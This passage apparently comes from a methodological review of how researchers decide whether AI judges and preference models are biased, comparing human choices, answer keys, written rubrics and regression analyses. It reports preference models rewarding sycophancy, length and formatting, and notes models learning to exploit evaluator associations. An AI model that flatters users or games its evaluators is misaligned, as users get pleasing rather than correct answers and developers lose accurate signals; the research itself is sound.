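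This standard has the advantage of applying to any kind of answer, and the people who use an assistant have some authority over what counts as helpful. It also supports the finding that preference models magnify tendencies that are weak in their training data, because that finding compares the models with the choices they are supposed to predict.

Comparing evaluators with human choices cannot show whether the people themselves are biased. If human choices define a good answer, then Chatbot Arena's voters cannot be too fond of long answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers cannot be too fond of agreement. The standard can also make an improvement look like an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. The researchers call this overcorrection, but a developer who wanted to eliminate flattery would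 probably consider it progress.

For four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features, the annotators were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed an assessment for AI work. Each could judge at most three pairs per feature. Their choices may differ from those of an expert, or of a user who faces the consequences of an answer.

### Known answers as the standard

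For factual questions, researchers can compare the evaluator's judgments with the truth. Sharma and colleagues did this with misconceptions, and similar comparisons using answer keys showed that a high score from a judge had little to do with knowledge. Researchers can also use this standard to identify human errors, even if five crowdworkers all prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction.

Checking a judge against answer keys covers only part of what users ask for. There is no answer key for how warmly to reply to someone whose friend has stopped calling, and a judge that matched every answer key could still score unreadable prose above readable prose.

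GPT-4 supplied many of the misconceptions and part of their verification, so the ground truth has the same kind of measurement error as any other label. Sharma and colleagues recommend a larger, more thoroughly checked set for a definitive test.

### A written specification as the standard

A developer can also state what an evaluator should reward and then test whether it departs from that. Dubois and colleagues base the AlpacaEval correction on such a statement, which readers can examine and dispute. They argue that a benchmark should prioritize content over style, and that it should not depend heavily on whether someone asked a model to be brief, because users think of the benchmark as comparing models rather than models with particular instructions.

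A positive length slope may result from the instructions given to the autograder. The rubric in *Skewed Score* reserves its highest score for complete answers with "deep understanding and insightful connections". In the paper's example, a question about which parts of wartime aircraft to reinforce, a one-sentence answer earns about 3 points, while an answer that explains the reasoning and perhaps its wider implications earns 9 or 10. An autograder that followed this rubric would usually score longer answers higher, and prompting it to ignore length might make it follow the rubric less well.

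A specification can also be clear but bad. The rubric for social harmony, for example, required a judge to reward answers that left users' factual errors uncorrected. An evaluator that followed it perfectly would have no fault by that standard.

Whether a preference counts as a bias can depend on the standard used to judge it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference models favoured structured answers about as strongly as people did, so there was nothing wrong if human choices are the standard. The same preference was the worst bias in the study if the standard is a specification under which formatting should not count. An answer key could not be used to judge it, because the structured and unstructured versions were supposed to make the same claims.

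Researchers can address this by choosing the standard before they fit the regression, and by choosing it separately for each kind of question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to doing this with their rules for grading claims and answers. Their definition of sycophancy therefore includes the judgement that a plain agreement coefficient lacks, but the results will not convince people who disagree with the rules.

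### The case for using regressions anyway

The regressions are still useful to a developer about to train a model against an evaluator. The developer mainly wants to know what the model might learn to exploit, and an association may be enough of a warning. A preference model also learns from associations, whatever their cause, as the one trained on the WebGPT data did with length.

The objection about measurement error is also weaker here. Westfall and Yarkoni criticize conclusions about underlying qualities, such as truthfulness itself, and accept that a noisy measure may still be useful for prediction. If GPT-4's "agrees with the user" label helps predict which answers crowdworkers choose, a preference model could learn to reward whatever that label measures, even if it is only partly agreement.

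Regressions are also convenient. They need only the answers and the verdicts, so they work on a commercial judge whose internal workings are secret. Dubois and colleagues note that, by contrast, methods that train a preference model to separate length from quality cannot be applied directly to a closed judge. A regression can also reuse existing verdicts, and testing another feature may require only a new column of counts.

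Regressions are well suited to screening dozens of features, but a developer who finds a suspicious one can usually afford to test it by rewriting answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their online annotators $1 per submission. At that rate, three judgements on each of 100 rewritten pairs would cost about $300 per feature.

The defence covers regressions used as warnings, but many in this field are also used to adjust results. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena use their coefficients to change published rankings, which assumes that the feature affects the verdict and deserves no credit. A wrong adjustment can move a worse model above a better one, which is more serious than the extra testing caused by a wrong warning.
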